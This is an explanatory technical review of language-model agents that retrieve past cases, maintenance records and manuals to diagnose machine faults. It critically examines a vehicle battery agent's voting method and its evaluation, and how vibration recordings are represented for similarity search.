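# Language model agents that search past cases and maintenance records to diagnose faults in engineered systems

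## Fault diagnosis, maintenance records and models that search before answering

*Case-based reasoning for diagnosis applications* (Göker, Howlett and Price, 2006) defines fault diagnosis as identifying the root cause of a system's abnormal behavior from its symptoms, state, specifications and operating conditions. It uses a separate term, troubleshooting, for finding the remedy. Engineers have written software for both jobs since the 1980s. The newest kind searches for similar past states of the machine, old repair records and passages from manuals. It then passes the results to a large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which names a fault and recommends an action.

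### Four tasks, one bearing

A roller in a paper machine turns in a bearing at each end, and a sensor on the bearing housing measures vibration. Suppose a small pit forms in the outer ring of one bearing.

Detecting the fault means noticing that something has changed. Plants mostly do this with thresholds. An analyst sets a limit for each monitored component, and the monitoring software raises an alarm when a vibration measure passes it. Identifying the fault means naming it. Each ball that rolls over the pit makes a small knock, and the bearing's geometry and the shaft speed determine how often the knocks occur, so a peak at that frequency points to the outer ring. An alarm alone does not identify the fault, because a loose cable or a failing sensor can also trip the threshold while the bearing is fine.

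Judging severity is harder because bearing damage does not grow steadily. Löwenmark, Strömbergsson and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation*, describe faults whose vibration signal rises enough for an analyst to write a warning and then almost vanishes. Choosing an action is harder still because it depends on facts that are not in the vibration signal. An analyst deciding whether to keep watching, add lubricant, or replace the bearing will want to know when the next planned stop is and how easy the bearing is to remove.

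Löwenmark and colleagues interviewed analysts from the process industry in northern Sweden and from a supplier of monitoring systems. They report that current monitoring systems detect and classify most faults but raise many false alarms, and that people still do most of the work of judging severity, estimating remaining life and deciding on maintenance. The analysts said a better tool would help most with judging severity.

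### What the records hold, and what they leave out

Sensor history is the largest store of data available to search. At the paper mill in the Löwenmark study, the system normally saves a 6.4-second vibration recording four times a day for each signal, plus average levels hundreds of times a day. Almost none of this data has a label showing whether the bearing was healthy at the time. An alarm log also records when a value crossed a limit, but not why.

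Work orders, which request or document maintenance jobs, look more promising. *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance* (2026) lists what one should contain: a description of the issue, the equipment, a priority, and estimated and actual labor hours. Real orders often contain less. *Plant Memory* (2026) describes a month of orders from a rice processing plant that recorded cost, quantity and material but mostly omitted symptom, root cause, downtime and the action taken. One elevator had three separate orders that month, for a bearing, a sprocket and "general maintenance", and nothing connected them as one recurring problem. Some bearing replacements were tagged "preventive" and comparable jobs "corrective". Lukens (2023), in a tutorial on maintenance text, also describes miscoded data and adds that technicians rarely use the field for marking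 a breakdown.

Inconsistent wording also hides recurring faults. At one factory, researchers from NIST, the US standards institute, read the work orders by hand and found more than 40 hydraulic leaks in three months. Nobody had noticed the pattern because technicians described the leaks in different words.

*Wind Turbine Maintenance Log Labelling Framework* (2026) describes a deeper limit of its archive of 16,316 records, which is that a work order documents an intervention. Establishing whether anything had failed, and why, takes other evidence, such as sensor data and alarm logs. An order for a new bearing may mean that the old one had cracked or merely that it was due for replacement. Standard failure codes help with counting. The work order framework used a language model and an ISO standard to draw up 137 failure and maintenance codes for water-cooled chillers, then labelled old orders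 with them. But a code added later cannot recover a cause that nobody recorded.

Analysts' notes come closer to a diagnosis. In a three-sentence note from the paper mill, translated from Swedish, an analyst reports an outer-ring defect in a drive-side bearing that is visible at the other end of the roller. The analyst also says that the drive-side sensor is broken and asks for a new one. But the note belongs to the whole component, which normally has two to four signal streams, so a program that attaches it to every stream will label some signals with a fault they do not show.

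The advantage of manuals and service bulletins is that somebody has checked them. Göker and colleagues rate them above trouble tickets as source material because help-desk workers aim to close tickets, not to explain their reasoning. But a manual lacks the history of the particular machine and doesn't cover unusual problems. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, give an example from the shipbuilder Electric Boat, where awkward problems with fitting mechanical equipment kept recurring and costing money because no regular procedure covered them.

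The last kind of record is the failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) table, which engineers usually draw up at the design stage to list how parts or process steps could fail. Okazaki, Kaminishi and colleagues (2025), in *Fault Cause Identification across Manufacturing Lines*, show a typical row for the step "component placement", in which the failure is misalignment, the cause is incorrect robot teaching, the effect is a failed assembly, and the remedy is to review the teaching procedure. Because such a row is a forecast, it doesn't show that the failure ever happened. Okazaki and colleagues also point out that risk scores are often preliminary or missing in a line's first worksheets, that each production line has its own vocabulary, and that only the table's layout implies how its cells relate.

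### Language models, embeddings and search

A large language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict the next fragment of a text. That training gives it broad knowledge of machinery and some ability to reason in words, but not knowledge of a particular pump's repair history. Models also have trouble with raw readings. In *Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?*, McCabe, Lukens and Huang (2026) tested models on a simulated appliance and found that they struggled to identify faults consistently from sensor information alone. The best models found the fault by narrowing the list of possibilities over several rounds.

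Searching by meaning relies on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or a signal, built so that similar items get similar lists. A common way to compare a query q with a stored item c is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings E(q) and E(c):

sim(q, c) = E(q) · E(c) / (‖E(q)‖ ‖E(c)‖)

A value near 1 means the two lists point in nearly the same direction. Top-K retrieval returns the K stored items (five, for instance) with the highest scores, even when all of them are poor matches. Hatalis, Christou and Kondapalli (2025), in *Review of Case-Based Reasoning for LLM Agents*, therefore define retrieval with a minimum score, so a search can return nothing.

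In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software finds relevant material and gives it to a language model, which writes its answer from that material. An operator can update the stored material without retraining the model, and a user can read the passages behind an answer. RAG makes hallucinated advice, meaning plausible statements that the evidence does not support, less likely but does not rule it out.

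In *From Prediction to Prescription*, Deng, Namoano and colleagues (2024) describe a program that diagnoses faults in a linear actuator, a device that pushes or pulls in a straight line. The program turns a new sensor record into an embedding, measures its distance to every stored record and takes the five nearest, each with its known fault. The language model GPT-4 uses these to write a short diagnosis. It then writes its own search queries, such as how to repair spalling (flaking metal) in a ball screw, and summarizes the results as maintenance advice.

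That program runs two searches. One retrieves stored sensor records of past cases, which show how this kind of machine behaved and what turned out to be wrong with it. The other retrieves general repair advice from manuals and reference works for a fault of that name. The distinction matters because the program can retrieve a closely matching case that records a bad repair, or a correct manual passage about a fault the machine does not have. *VBFDD-Agent for Electric Vehicle Battery Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Chan, Chen and Pan, 2026) describes a vehicle battery agent that separates the two searches in the same way.

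In the stricter sense, an agent is a language model that chooses and calls tools over several steps. Löwenmark and colleagues give the example of asking which sensor positions have had the most faults. A single search would return only a handful of notes about faults, which wouldn't answer the question, but an agent can run a filtered query for each position and compare the counts. Researchers also use the word more loosely, for systems such as the actuator program, in which the model words its own queries but the designers fixed the order of the steps.

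### An older idea: case-based reasoning

Case-based reasoning is a research field that studies how to solve new problems by looking up old ones. It grew out of Roger Schank's work on human memory. Janet Kolodner built the field's first system at Yale in the early 1980s, and it answered questions about the travels of a former US Secretary of State. Aamodt and Plaza give the example of a drilling engineer who has experienced two blow-outs. When measurements start to resemble those from one of the blow-outs, the engineer remembers it and avoids repeating a mistake made that time.

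Their paper gave the field its standard description, a cycle of four steps. Retrieve finds the most similar past case or cases. Reuse applies the old solution to the new problem, either unchanged or adapted to the differences. Revise tests the proposed solution and repairs it if it fails. Retain stores whatever is worth keeping, including failures. *A General Retrieval-Augmented Generation Framework for Multimodal Case-Based Reasoning Applications* (2025) represents a complete case as a triple (P, S, R) of problem, solution and result. A new case starts with only P. Reuse supplies S, and R is known only after S is tried.

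Aamodt and Plaza say the evaluation in Revise usually happens outside the software, because somebody has to apply the solution to the real problem. The result may take a while, from a few hours to several months in their medical example. The system may store the case in the meantime, but must mark it as not yet evaluated.

Cassiopée was an early industrial system for troubleshooting the CFM56-3 engines of the Boeing 737. Cheetham and Watson (2006) report in *Fielded applications of case-based reasoning* that troubleshooting took up about half of airplane downtime and that the project aimed to halve diagnosis time. The developers first tried to fill the case memory from a maintenance database of 30,000 records. According to Göker and colleagues, the records contained nothing useful for diagnosing the fault, so the developers went through them and wrote the cases by hand. In use, the program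 built a fault tree from the current cases, asked the mechanic the question that would narrow the possibilities most, and then retrieved similar cases. The engine's manufacturer could check the cases that airlines reported and send out updates on CD-ROM, so people did much of the work of revising and retaining cases. ICARUS, a locomotive system in service from 1997, used simpler cases, each consisting of a repair and the fault messages from the period before it.

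A language model changes the reuse step more than the others. Older programs needed a predefined vocabulary and hand-written rules for adapting a solution to each kind of difference between the old case and the new one. Hatalis and colleagues express the modern version as a single call to the model, with the new problem and the retrieved cases as input. The model can interpret "hyd leak" and its variants, and it can adjust a repair to a machine that nobody wrote rules for. However, engineers could read and correct the old rules, and they have nothing equivalent to inspect when a model alters a repair for no good reason.

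Many current systems drop the second half of the cycle. *Transferable Expertise for Autonomous Agents via Real-World Case-Based Learning* (2026) reports that most work with language models uses past cases only as examples in the prompt. Hatalis and colleagues review one system that uses only the retrieval step and another that runs the full cycle during development but a shortened one in deployment. The battery agent stops after writing its advice. Its operators can add cases to the memory, but the design has no step for checking whether a recommendation worked.

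The omission can be avoided. *Memento* (2025) describes a system for agents outside maintenance that evaluates every action and stores the situation, the action and the resulting score together. A plant has no such automatic score, so someone has to go back after the repair, check whether the vibration has gone, and record the result. The rice plant's orders suggest that this rarely happens. If a plant stores an agent's advice without this check, later searches will return untested guesses as if they were experience.

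### Why plants want this, and what an error costs

Faults are scarce. In the battery study, 0.18% of the 5.5 million records from ten electric vehicles were abnormal. A conventional classifier needs many examples of each fault, while a search can in principle work from one good precedent. Scarcity also limits search, because the rarest faults may have no precedent in the memory.

Expertise also tends to be concentrated in a few people. Lockheed built Clavier, its case-based system for loading the ovens that cure aircraft parts, because only a handful of experienced staff knew how to do the job and there was almost no theory to teach. The company wanted others to be able to do the work and new staff to learn it. When such experts retire, their employers lose whatever knowledge they never recorded, and Okazaki and colleagues note that less experienced operators often struggle even to list the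 plausible causes of a fault. The remaining experts spend much of their time on alarms, fewer than 20% of which are informative, according to an estimate in the Löwenmark study.

Retrieving the wrong document is harder to notice and does more harm in fault diagnosis than in office search, where the reader usually spots the error and loses only a minute. A diagnostic agent blends the document into fluent advice before a technician sees it, so the first sign of a mismatch may be a repair that changes nothing. By then, a pitted bearing may have been left running, or the plant may have stopped a production line to replace a healthy one. A misdiagnosed fault in a high-voltage battery or an oil well can injure people. Chan and colleagues accept that rare, unseen or safety-critical fault patterns may still need an expert to verify them. Operators would then depend on scarce specialists for the faults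 most likely to lack a precedent.

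## A vehicle battery agent, from sensor reading to repair advice

VBFDD-Agent, a vehicle battery agent built by Chan and colleagues, first turns one set of readings into a paragraph of text. It then finds similar paragraphs from past cases and chooses an alarm code for the new one by a vote among their codes. A second search uses the chosen code to find passages in maintenance manuals. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, is used only in the last step, to write a diagnosis and advice. The steps always run in this order, so VBFDD-Agent is an agent in the looser sense.

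One printed case concerns a parked car with its battery about 30% full. The pack is at 344.3 V under a light load, its cell voltages are close together, the insulation is good, and the temperature varies only mildly across the pack. None of these readings suggests a battery problem. The agent nevertheless reported an active temperature alarm in the motor controller, the electronics that drive the motor, and advised checking its cooling system. Going through the steps in order helps show where that alarm came from.

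### Readings and alarm codes

The data come from the National Data Alliance of New Energy Vehicles and cover ten electric vehicles over about six months. About 3.87 million of the 5,504,260 records come from driving, and the rest from charging or standing still. Only 10,024 records are abnormal, and one vehicle, LB_33, has none. Chan and colleagues use 29 variables from each record, including speed, current, voltage and temperature. The recorded temperatures range from −40°C to 210°C, which look more like the limits of a sensor's scale than temperatures inside a working battery.

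Each record also lists the alarms that were on at that moment. The data contain at least 19 kinds of abnormal condition, such as an overheating battery or a brake system alarm, and several can occur together. A single whole number, the alarm code, stores the combination:

a = Σ_b 2^b · y_b

Here y_b is 1 if alarm b is on and 0 if it is off. If only alarm 2 is on, the code is 2² = 4. If alarm 3 is also on, the code is 4 + 8 = 12. Code 0 means no alarm is on.

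### From numbers to a paragraph

Language models process raw readings poorly, so the software first rewrites each record as prose. It calculates a few extra quantities, such as the estimated power and the gaps between the highest and lowest cell voltages and between the highest and lowest temperatures. It then fills in a fixed template that covers the vehicle's operating state, the consistency of the cell voltages, the temperatures and the insulation, and ends with an interpretation of the risks.

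Hand-written rules determine the descriptive phrases. A wide gap between cell voltages can mean that the cells differ in capacity or resistance, and low insulation resistance can mean a leakage risk. The rules also account for operating conditions, because a voltage gap can be more revealing when the battery is nearly empty or under heavy load. In another printed case, a parked car with almost no charge left has a gap of 84 millivolts, which the rules label as pronounced dispersion at low charge. The rules therefore supply much of the expert judgment before the search begins and before the language model receives any input.

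Each description covers a single record, so it doesn't show how a reading has changed over time. An 84-millivolt gap gets the same description whether it has doubled in a week or been stable for a year, although a mechanic would treat the two cases differently. The descriptions also share most of their wording because they follow the same template. Depending on how the software measures similarity, this could make nearly all the scores high and close together.

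The designers kept the alarm fields out of the description so that it would not contain the answers, and used those fields only as the answers to predict. Chan and colleagues call this a leakage-free design.

### A vote among similar records

The case memory H is a list of pairs (d_j, a_j), each a past description with its alarm code. It doesn't hold what a mechanic later found or what repair worked, so these are thin cases by the standards of case-based reasoning. For a new description d, the software computes a similarity to every stored description and keeps the K highest:

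s_j = Sim(φ(d), φ(d_j))

N_K(d) = the K cases j in H with the largest s_j

The function φ puts the text into a standard form. Each of the K neighbors then votes for its own alarm code, with its similarity as the weight of its vote:

â = the code a that maximizes Σ s_j · 1[a_j = a], summed over the cases j in N_K(d)

The bracket equals 1 when neighbor j has code a and 0 otherwise. Giving near neighbors more weight than distant ones is an old idea. *The Distance-Weighted k-Nearest-Neighbor Rule* (Dudani, 1976) worked it out for classification in general.

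Suppose the five nearest records have similarities 0.92, 0.90, 0.89, 0.85 and 0.84, and alarm codes 0, 4, 4, 0 and 0. The result depends on how many records are included in the vote, since the top three give code 4 and all five give code 0.

| K | Total for code 0 | Total for code 4 | Predicted code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 1.79 | 4 |
| 4 | 1.77 | 1.79 | 4 |
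| 5 | 2.61 | 1.79 | 0 |

The agent reports an alarm when it uses three neighbors but a healthy vehicle when it uses five. The fifth neighbor has 91% of the first neighbor's weight, so the result here is close to an unweighted count.

Li, Gou and Yang (2017) explain that a few noisy or mislabeled records can decide the result when K is small, while a large K brings in neighbors from other classes. The battery data has about 548 normal records for every abnormal one. If the case memory keeps anything like that proportion, each extra neighbor is more likely to be a normal record that merely looks similar, so a larger K will tend to hide faults. The battery paper's text gives neither K nor the similarity function, so readers can't tell how close the votes were.

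Whatever the value of K, the vote can also only return a code that some stored case carries, because a code that none of the neighbors carries gets a total of zero and loses to any code that one of them does. Suppose the memory has many records with code 4 and many with code 8, but none with code 12, which means both alarms at once. If a vehicle arrives with both alarms, the vote will return 4 or 8 and drop the other alarm.

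This problem is well known in multi-label classification, where one item can carry several labels. Tsoumakas, Katakis and Vlahavas, in *Random k-Labelsets for Multi-Label Classification*, describe label powerset, a method that treats each combination of labels in the training data as its own class. It can predict only combinations it has already seen, and they note that test data typically contains new ones. Many combinations are also rare. In one video dataset they examined, 4,104 of the 6,555 occurred exactly once.

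Their remedy is to train many classifiers on small random groups of labels and then vote on each label separately. VBFDD-Agent could similarly vote on each alarm instead of on the whole code. If three equally similar neighbors have codes 3, 5 and 6, each of the first three alarms is on in two of them, so the vote turns on all three and gives code 7, which no neighbor has. Code 7 may be wrong. Voting on whole codes returns only combinations that have occurred before, and it preserves any tendency for certain alarms to appear together.

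One baseline in the battery study, a classifier chain, doesn't have this limit. It predicts the labels one after another and uses each prediction as an input to the next. *Classifier Chains* (2019) explains that a chain searches all 2^L combinations of L labels, while label powerset narrows the search space. For 19 alarms there are 524,288 possible combinations, nearly all of which must be missing from any real case memory.

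### From a code to written advice

The software decodes the winning number into alarm names, written ψ(â), and adds them to the description. With this longer text as the query, it takes the R most similar passages from the maintenance knowledge base:

P_R(d, â) = the R passages c with the largest Sim(φ(d ⊕ ψ(â)), φ(c))

The symbol ⊕ means that two texts are joined. Chan and colleagues compiled the knowledge base from public maintenance manuals, safety guidelines, technical documents and specification sheets from several manufacturers. The description template has no field for make or model, so the query doesn't specify which car's manual to search for.

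An error in the vote also affects this search. If the vote drops one of two alarms, the query won't include that alarm's name, and the search will probably miss the passages about it.

The language model receives everything gathered so far, which the paper calls the evidence package:

E = {d, â, ψ(â), N_K(d), P_R(d, â)}

The package contains the description, the predicted code, the alarm names, the similar cases and the manual passages. The model must answer in a fixed format with fields for the alarm code, the alarm types, a summary, recommended actions and a summary of the evidence.

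By this point the vote has already produced the preliminary diagnosis. For the parked car, the description template has no field for the motor controller. The alarm came from the codes of similar records, and the language model put it into a sentence. The model also receives those records, including the ones that were outvoted, so it could in principle flag a missing alarm or a narrow result. Chan and colleagues don't report whether it ever did.

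### Results, vehicle by vehicle

In the first test, the methods only have to classify each record as normal or abnormal. All of them are nearly perfect, though the agent does slightly worse than some of the trained baselines on certain vehicles. Chan and colleagues attribute this to the agent's lack of a training stage. They also argue that simple features can't clearly separate most of the faults, but they base this on a plot of only two variables, total voltage and charge. Conventional models given the numerical features separated abnormal from normal records almost perfectly.

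The harder test is to name every active alarm. The main score, micro-F1, pools all the alarm decisions for a vehicle. Precision is the share of predicted alarms that are real, recall is the share of real alarms that the method predicts, and

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The agent's mean micro-F1 is 0.954 over the nine vehicles with faults. Its lowest scores are 0.828 on LB_74 and 0.838 on LB_47. LB_47 has the most varied faults, and every baseline except the self-training method does worst or close to worst on it.

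| Vehicle | VBFDD-Agent | Classifier chain | Separate logistic regressions | Support vector machine | Self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LB_04 | 1.000 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.400 |
| LB_24 | 0.961 | 0.974 | 0.976 | 0.985 | 0.952 |
| LB_41 | 1.000 | 0.926 | 0.902 | 0.866 | 0.787 |
| LB_42 | 0.984 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.849 | 0.984 |
| LB_47 | 0.838 | 0.575 | 0.576 | 0.558 | 0.572 |
| LB_57 | 0.994 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
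| LB_70 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| LB_74 | 0.828 | 0.765 | 0.742 | 0.786 | 0.564 |
| LB_79 | 0.980 | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.839 |
| Mean | 0.954 | 0.879 | 0.870 | 0.855 | 0.787 |

A fifth baseline, multi-output logistic regression, matches the separate logistic regressions in every figure, so the comparison really involves four rivals.

The agent beats all five baselines on four vehicles, ties on one, and loses to at least one baseline on the other four. Two vehicles, LB_04 and LB_47, account for nearly nine-tenths of its average lead over the classifier chain. The LB_04 result looks fragile. Four of the baselines have a precision of exactly 0.500 there and the fifth has exactly 0.250, which suggests that this vehicle contributed very few alarms, perhaps only one, even though it has a ninth of the weight in the mean.

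The agent won more convincingly on vehicle LB_47, but it missed some faults. The published precision and F1 values imply that its recall was about 0.79. The separate logistic regressions missed almost nothing, but about three in five of their alarms were false. The pattern is similar on LB_74, where the agent's precision was 0.960 but its recall was only about 0.73, compared with recall of 0.94 for the classifier chain and almost 1 for the support vector machine.

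So on the two difficult vehicles, the agent raised far fewer false alarms but missed more real ones. Whether that is better overall depends on what each error costs. *BatteryAgent* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses estimates of 5 million yuan for an undetected battery fault and 8,000 yuan for inspecting a vehicle. Those figures don't transfer directly, because an alarm is not the same as a fault, but if the ratio is at all similar, F1 is a poor guide because it treats the two kinds of error alike. A different decision threshold would also have changed the baselines' balance between false alarms and missed ones, and a single F1 value can't show by how much.

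Chan and colleagues also report a third score, micro-Jaccard, with a mean of 0.919. It adds no independent support because micro-Jaccard equals F1 / (2 − F1), where F1 is the micro-F1 score.

### What the agent had to predict

The correct answers in this test are alarms already recorded in the vehicle data. This makes the task easier to score, but it means the agent is trying to reproduce a signal that an operator could read directly. A high score shows that the descriptions and the case memory contain enough information to recover the alarm, but not whether the alarm was justified or what caused it.

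Fault labels in public battery data are often unclear. In *Public Battery Field Data*, Masse (2026) collected 37 releases of data from batteries in service, with 957 labeled or reported faults, and found that each paper defines a fault in its own way. One release counts 491 batteries from solar home systems as faulty because the operator diagnosed lost capacity when they came in for repair. Another marks 55 of 347 electric vehicles as abnormal without giving a reason. A third mixes faults that engineers reported with automatic shutdowns by charging stations, which is partly why Masse left its 5,680 flagged charging sessions out of the total. An alarm code is more like one of those shutdowns than a repairer's finding.

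The description also contains more information about some alarms than others. The template includes the highest battery temperature, so an alarm for a hot battery should be easy to infer. It includes nothing about the brakes or the motor controller, so the agent can get alarms for those parts right only if the description happens to resemble records in which the same alarm was on.

*Traceable Fault Diagnosis for Battery Energy Storage Systems* (Ru, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for grid storage batteries that avoids this guesswork. It looks up recorded alarms in a database and concentrates on whether they call for intervention. A language model drafts each database query, and conventional code checks it against a list of permitted tables and fields before running it. In preliminary internal tests, all the query plans passed with the check in place and none passed without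 it, but the second result means little because only checked plans could count as a success. The division of work is still sensible, because the assistant should read the actual alarm when it is available and save the reasoning for questions that the database can't answer.

### Where the good scores might come from

Vehicles in the battery study each produced an average of about 3,000 records a day. Neighboring records from the same trip will be almost identical, and an alarm that stays on for ten minutes will appear in many of them. If some of those records go into the case memory and others into the test set, the agent can find the right code by retrieving a record from moments earlier, without having to analyze the fault.

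The template includes the mileage, which may make such matches easier. A car's mileage only goes up, so two records with nearly the same figure may well come from the same car within a short time. How much this matters depends on the similarity function. Matching on mileage would explain how an agent could recover a motor controller alarm from a description that contains only battery readings and basic driving data.

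Even with the alarm fields withheld, preventing this kind of leakage requires a suitable division between the case memory and the test records, and Chan and colleagues don't state in the text how they divided them. The vehicle-by-vehicle results don't rule out leakage, because each vehicle's own past records may have been in the memory. Keeping all of a test vehicle's records out of the memory would show whether the agent can diagnose a car it has never seen. Zhou and colleagues separated vehicles in this way, assigning all of a vehicle's charging records to either training or validation.

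The same uncertainty makes it hard to tell how much the limit on unseen combinations matters. If the memory holds records from the same car and fault episode as the test records, it will already contain nearly every combination in the test, and the vote will appear to handle simultaneous faults better than it would on a new fleet. Chan and colleagues report that the agent recovers the main combinations well, but not how many of the tested combinations were missing from the memory.

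The paper credits its results to the descriptions, the retrieval and the language model's reasoning together, but reports no test without the model, so the model's contribution is unclear. Because the model's output repeats the alarm code, the scores might measure either the vote alone or the vote after the model's changes. Running the vote alone on the same records would show whether the model changed the scores.

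The baselines don't isolate the other parts either. They are mostly variants of logistic regression on numerical features, while the agent receives text and predicts from nearest neighbors. A nearest-neighbor method can reproduce small, irregular clusters of cases that a linear model can't separate, so the large gain on LB_47 might come from the change of method alone, with no benefit from turning the numbers into prose. Running the same weighted vote on the original numbers would test this.

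The "training-free" agent still needs stored records labeled with the correct alarm codes, just as the baselines need them for training. It doesn't have to be retrained when new records arrive, but neither does a plain nearest-neighbor classifier.

Zhou and colleagues come closer to measuring what each part of the system contributes. In their system, a trained classifier makes a prediction from ten battery features, and a language model reviews it using written rules. They tested the classifier alone, general language models alone and the complete system on 100 abnormal and 100 normal samples. The classifier alone missed 49 of the abnormal samples, and the complete system missed one. However, the language model could also answer "warning", which they accepted as a valid intermediate answer. Their reason was that every charging record from a faulty vehicle was labelled "abnormal", even those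 from before the fault had developed. This concern about the labels is fair, but some of the apparent improvement may come from allowing a third answer.

Some of the missing battery tests would not be hard to run, because Chan and colleagues have released their descriptions and the generated recommendations. Other researchers could try the vote with different values of K, leave each vehicle's own records out of the memory when diagnosing that vehicle, and compare the results with and without a language model.

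### Three cases and three experts

The agent is meant to give repair advice as well as predict alarms. To judge the advice, Chan and colleagues asked three battery experts with no conflict of interest to score it independently from 0 to 100. They print three cases, which they describe as representative, with an average score for each.

The agent's advice for the nearly empty car with the 84-millivolt gap scored 95. The agent recommended charging the car above 20% at once, scanning the battery management system for weak cells, and watching the gap during and after charging. Its advice for the parked car with the motor controller alarm scored 89. A third car was moving slowly with its battery 77% full and nothing wrong. The agent advised continuing routine monitoring and keeping to the inspection schedule, which scored 90.

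These scores show that three specialists found three pieces of advice sensible. They don't show how often the agent gives bad advice, because the paper doesn't print scores for a larger sample. The paper also gives no baseline for comparison, such as scores for the manual passage alone or for advice from the same language model without retrieval. The cases, which involve a low battery, a problem outside the battery, and a healthy car, are fairly mild. The scores therefore don't cover a suspected internal short circuit or a loss of insulation, where poor advice could be dangerous.

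In the second case, the summary states that the motor controller alarm "is active", but the agent had no access to the alarm fields. It had only a code predicted by a vote of similar records. That code was in the language model's evidence package, so the model didn't invent the alarm, but it presented a prediction as an observation. The agent then advises the technician to check whether the alarm persists after a restart, which won't help if the prediction is wrong and there was no alarm.

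A missed alarm would be worse. The summary for the healthy car states that no alarms are triggered, but this is also based on a predicted code. On LB_74, the agent missed about 27% of the real alarms. When a missed alarm leaves a record with code 0, the same process could produce the same statement and the same advice to carry on as normal. A technician reading the summary could not tell whether the absence of alarms was confirmed or only predicted by a vote of 2.61 to 1.79.

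Chan and colleagues describe the agent as decision support, not a replacement for experts. They acknowledge that its diagnoses depend on the coverage and quality of the case memory, and that its advice depends on how complete, reliable and current the manuals are. A poor description can lead to poor retrieval and weaken every later step. They want retrieved evidence to constrain the language model so that it gives fewer unsupported or overly general answers. In the motor controller case, the constraint would also have to reflect whether the code was predicted or came from the car. The designers could label the code as predicted, include the vote totals, and show the car's actual alarm beside it when available.

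## Finding past operating states that resemble the present one

The vehicle battery agent searches single records that a template has turned into text. Many machines need a more careful search. A vibration sensor can produce more than a thousand numbers a second, and the same reading can mean different things at different machine speeds. The designer must decide how much time a case covers, how to represent it, how to measure similarity, which cases to rule out beforehand, how many to return, and when to return none. The language model can reason only about the cases it receives, so these choices limit its diagnosis.

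### How much time a case should cover

MindRAG, the system that Löwenmark and colleagues built for the paper mill, treats each 6.4-second vibration recording as a separate item. They show two searches for the same roller, using recordings made a day apart. About two weeks earlier, an analyst had noted an outer-ring defect there, adding that levels were low but should be watched. On the first day, the closest match was a recording from a drying cylinder with a request for a new sensor in its note. On the second day, the defect showed more clearly, and the closest match was a recording from a drying cylinder made eleven days before an order for a new bearing. Löwenmark and colleagues think the first pair matched because of similar background noise.

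An agent that searched on only one of those days would have had a one-sided view of the roller. Searching with several recordings and comparing the results reduces that risk. Each case can also cover a longer period. Dimidov and Frank (2026), in *Time-Series Retrieval for Grounding Multimodal Language Models in Remaining Useful Life Prediction*, used windows of 30 operating cycles to estimate how long simulated aircraft engines would last. A window of that length can contain a trend, which a single reading cannot. But if a fault shows only briefly, a long window can make it hard to distinguish from normal data.

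### Numbers, statistics, text or a spectrum

Keeping the raw readings is simplest, but a long recording takes up too much of a prompt. The system in *Sensor-Level Fault Diagnosis for Automotive Software Validation Using Large Language Models* (2026) therefore cuts each recording into fixed windows and gives the model a few descriptors of each.

Lee, Vidyaratne and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring LLM-based Frameworks for Fault Diagnosis*, tested whether such summaries help. They simulated ten days of hourly data from nine sensors in a heating, ventilation and air-conditioning (HVAC) system, with refrigerant leaks, compressor faults and blocked filters. A small language model, GPT-4.1-nano, used a window of recent data to classify the latest hour as normal or abnormal. The data came as a raw table, as statistics such as the minimum, mean, standard deviation and trend, or as both. The model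 didn't search for past cases, so the test only compares input formats.

| Input | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.72–0.73 |
| Statistics and raw data | 0.72–0.73 | 0.88–0.95 | 0.79–0.83 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Raw data | 0.72–0.75 | 0.84–0.93 | 0.79–0.81 | 0.67–0.69 |
| Simple statistical rule, no language model | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.73 |

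The ranges cover four ways of adding examples of normal operation, none of which made a consistent difference.

Statistics gave the best F1 of the three formats, but the table mostly shows that they led the model to flag more hours. The simple rule caught every abnormal hour, with precision and accuracy both at 0.73. A detector that raises an alarm every hour would get the same figures if 73% of the hours were abnormal, and its F1 would be about 0.84. With statistics, the model also flagged almost every hour. The highest precision, 0.75, came from a setup with only raw data.

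The same problem affects the comparison of window lengths. With statistics as input, the small model's F1 was 0.81 for 24-hour windows, 0.84 for 36-hour windows and 0.82 for 48-hour windows. The model flagged nearly every hour in all three tests, so the differences may reflect only how many of the tested hours were faulty.

A more direct test comes from Ouarrad, Abboush and Rausch (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph-Guided Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*. They compared representations for the search itself, on a test rig that runs control software against a simulated car. Their preferred method measures how far each signal departs from a healthy run of the same drive:

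z = |mean in the faulty run − mean in the healthy run| / max(σ, ε)

Here σ is the signal's spread in the healthy run, and ε is a small floor that prevents division by almost zero. In one window, engine speed was off by 6,971 revolutions per minute and an exhaust recirculation pressure by 84,559 pascals. Comparing the raw differences would give most weight to the pressure, only because pascals are small units. The z-scores, 21.8 for engine speed and 4.3 for the pressure, correctly point to engine speed as the location of the fault.

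When each window was described by these mean scores and similar scores for the largest deviation, the closest match had the right fault location half the time, and the top three matches always included it. Raw numbers, text descriptions, sentence embeddings and a general-purpose method for time series all did worse. The text versions most resemble the battery agent's approach, so this is some evidence against turning numbers into prose before searching. The evidence is limited, though, because the engine data had only ten recordings and five possible fault locations. The method also needs a healthy run that follows the same drive second by second, which a test rig can provide but a paper mill can't.

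MindRAG compares recordings of rotating machines by their spectra, which show how strongly a machine vibrates at each frequency. Suppose a bearing's damaged outer ring produces 4.1 knocks per turn of the shaft. The spectrum then peaks at 20.5 Hz when the shaft runs at 300 turns a minute, and at 24.6 Hz when it runs at 360. MindRAG's standard spectrum has 3,200 values up to 500 Hz, so the peak moves by 26 places, and a position-by-position comparison fails to match the two peaks. The software therefore rescales each spectrum by shaft speed to get an order spectrum, in which the peak is at 4.1 per turn in both recordings.

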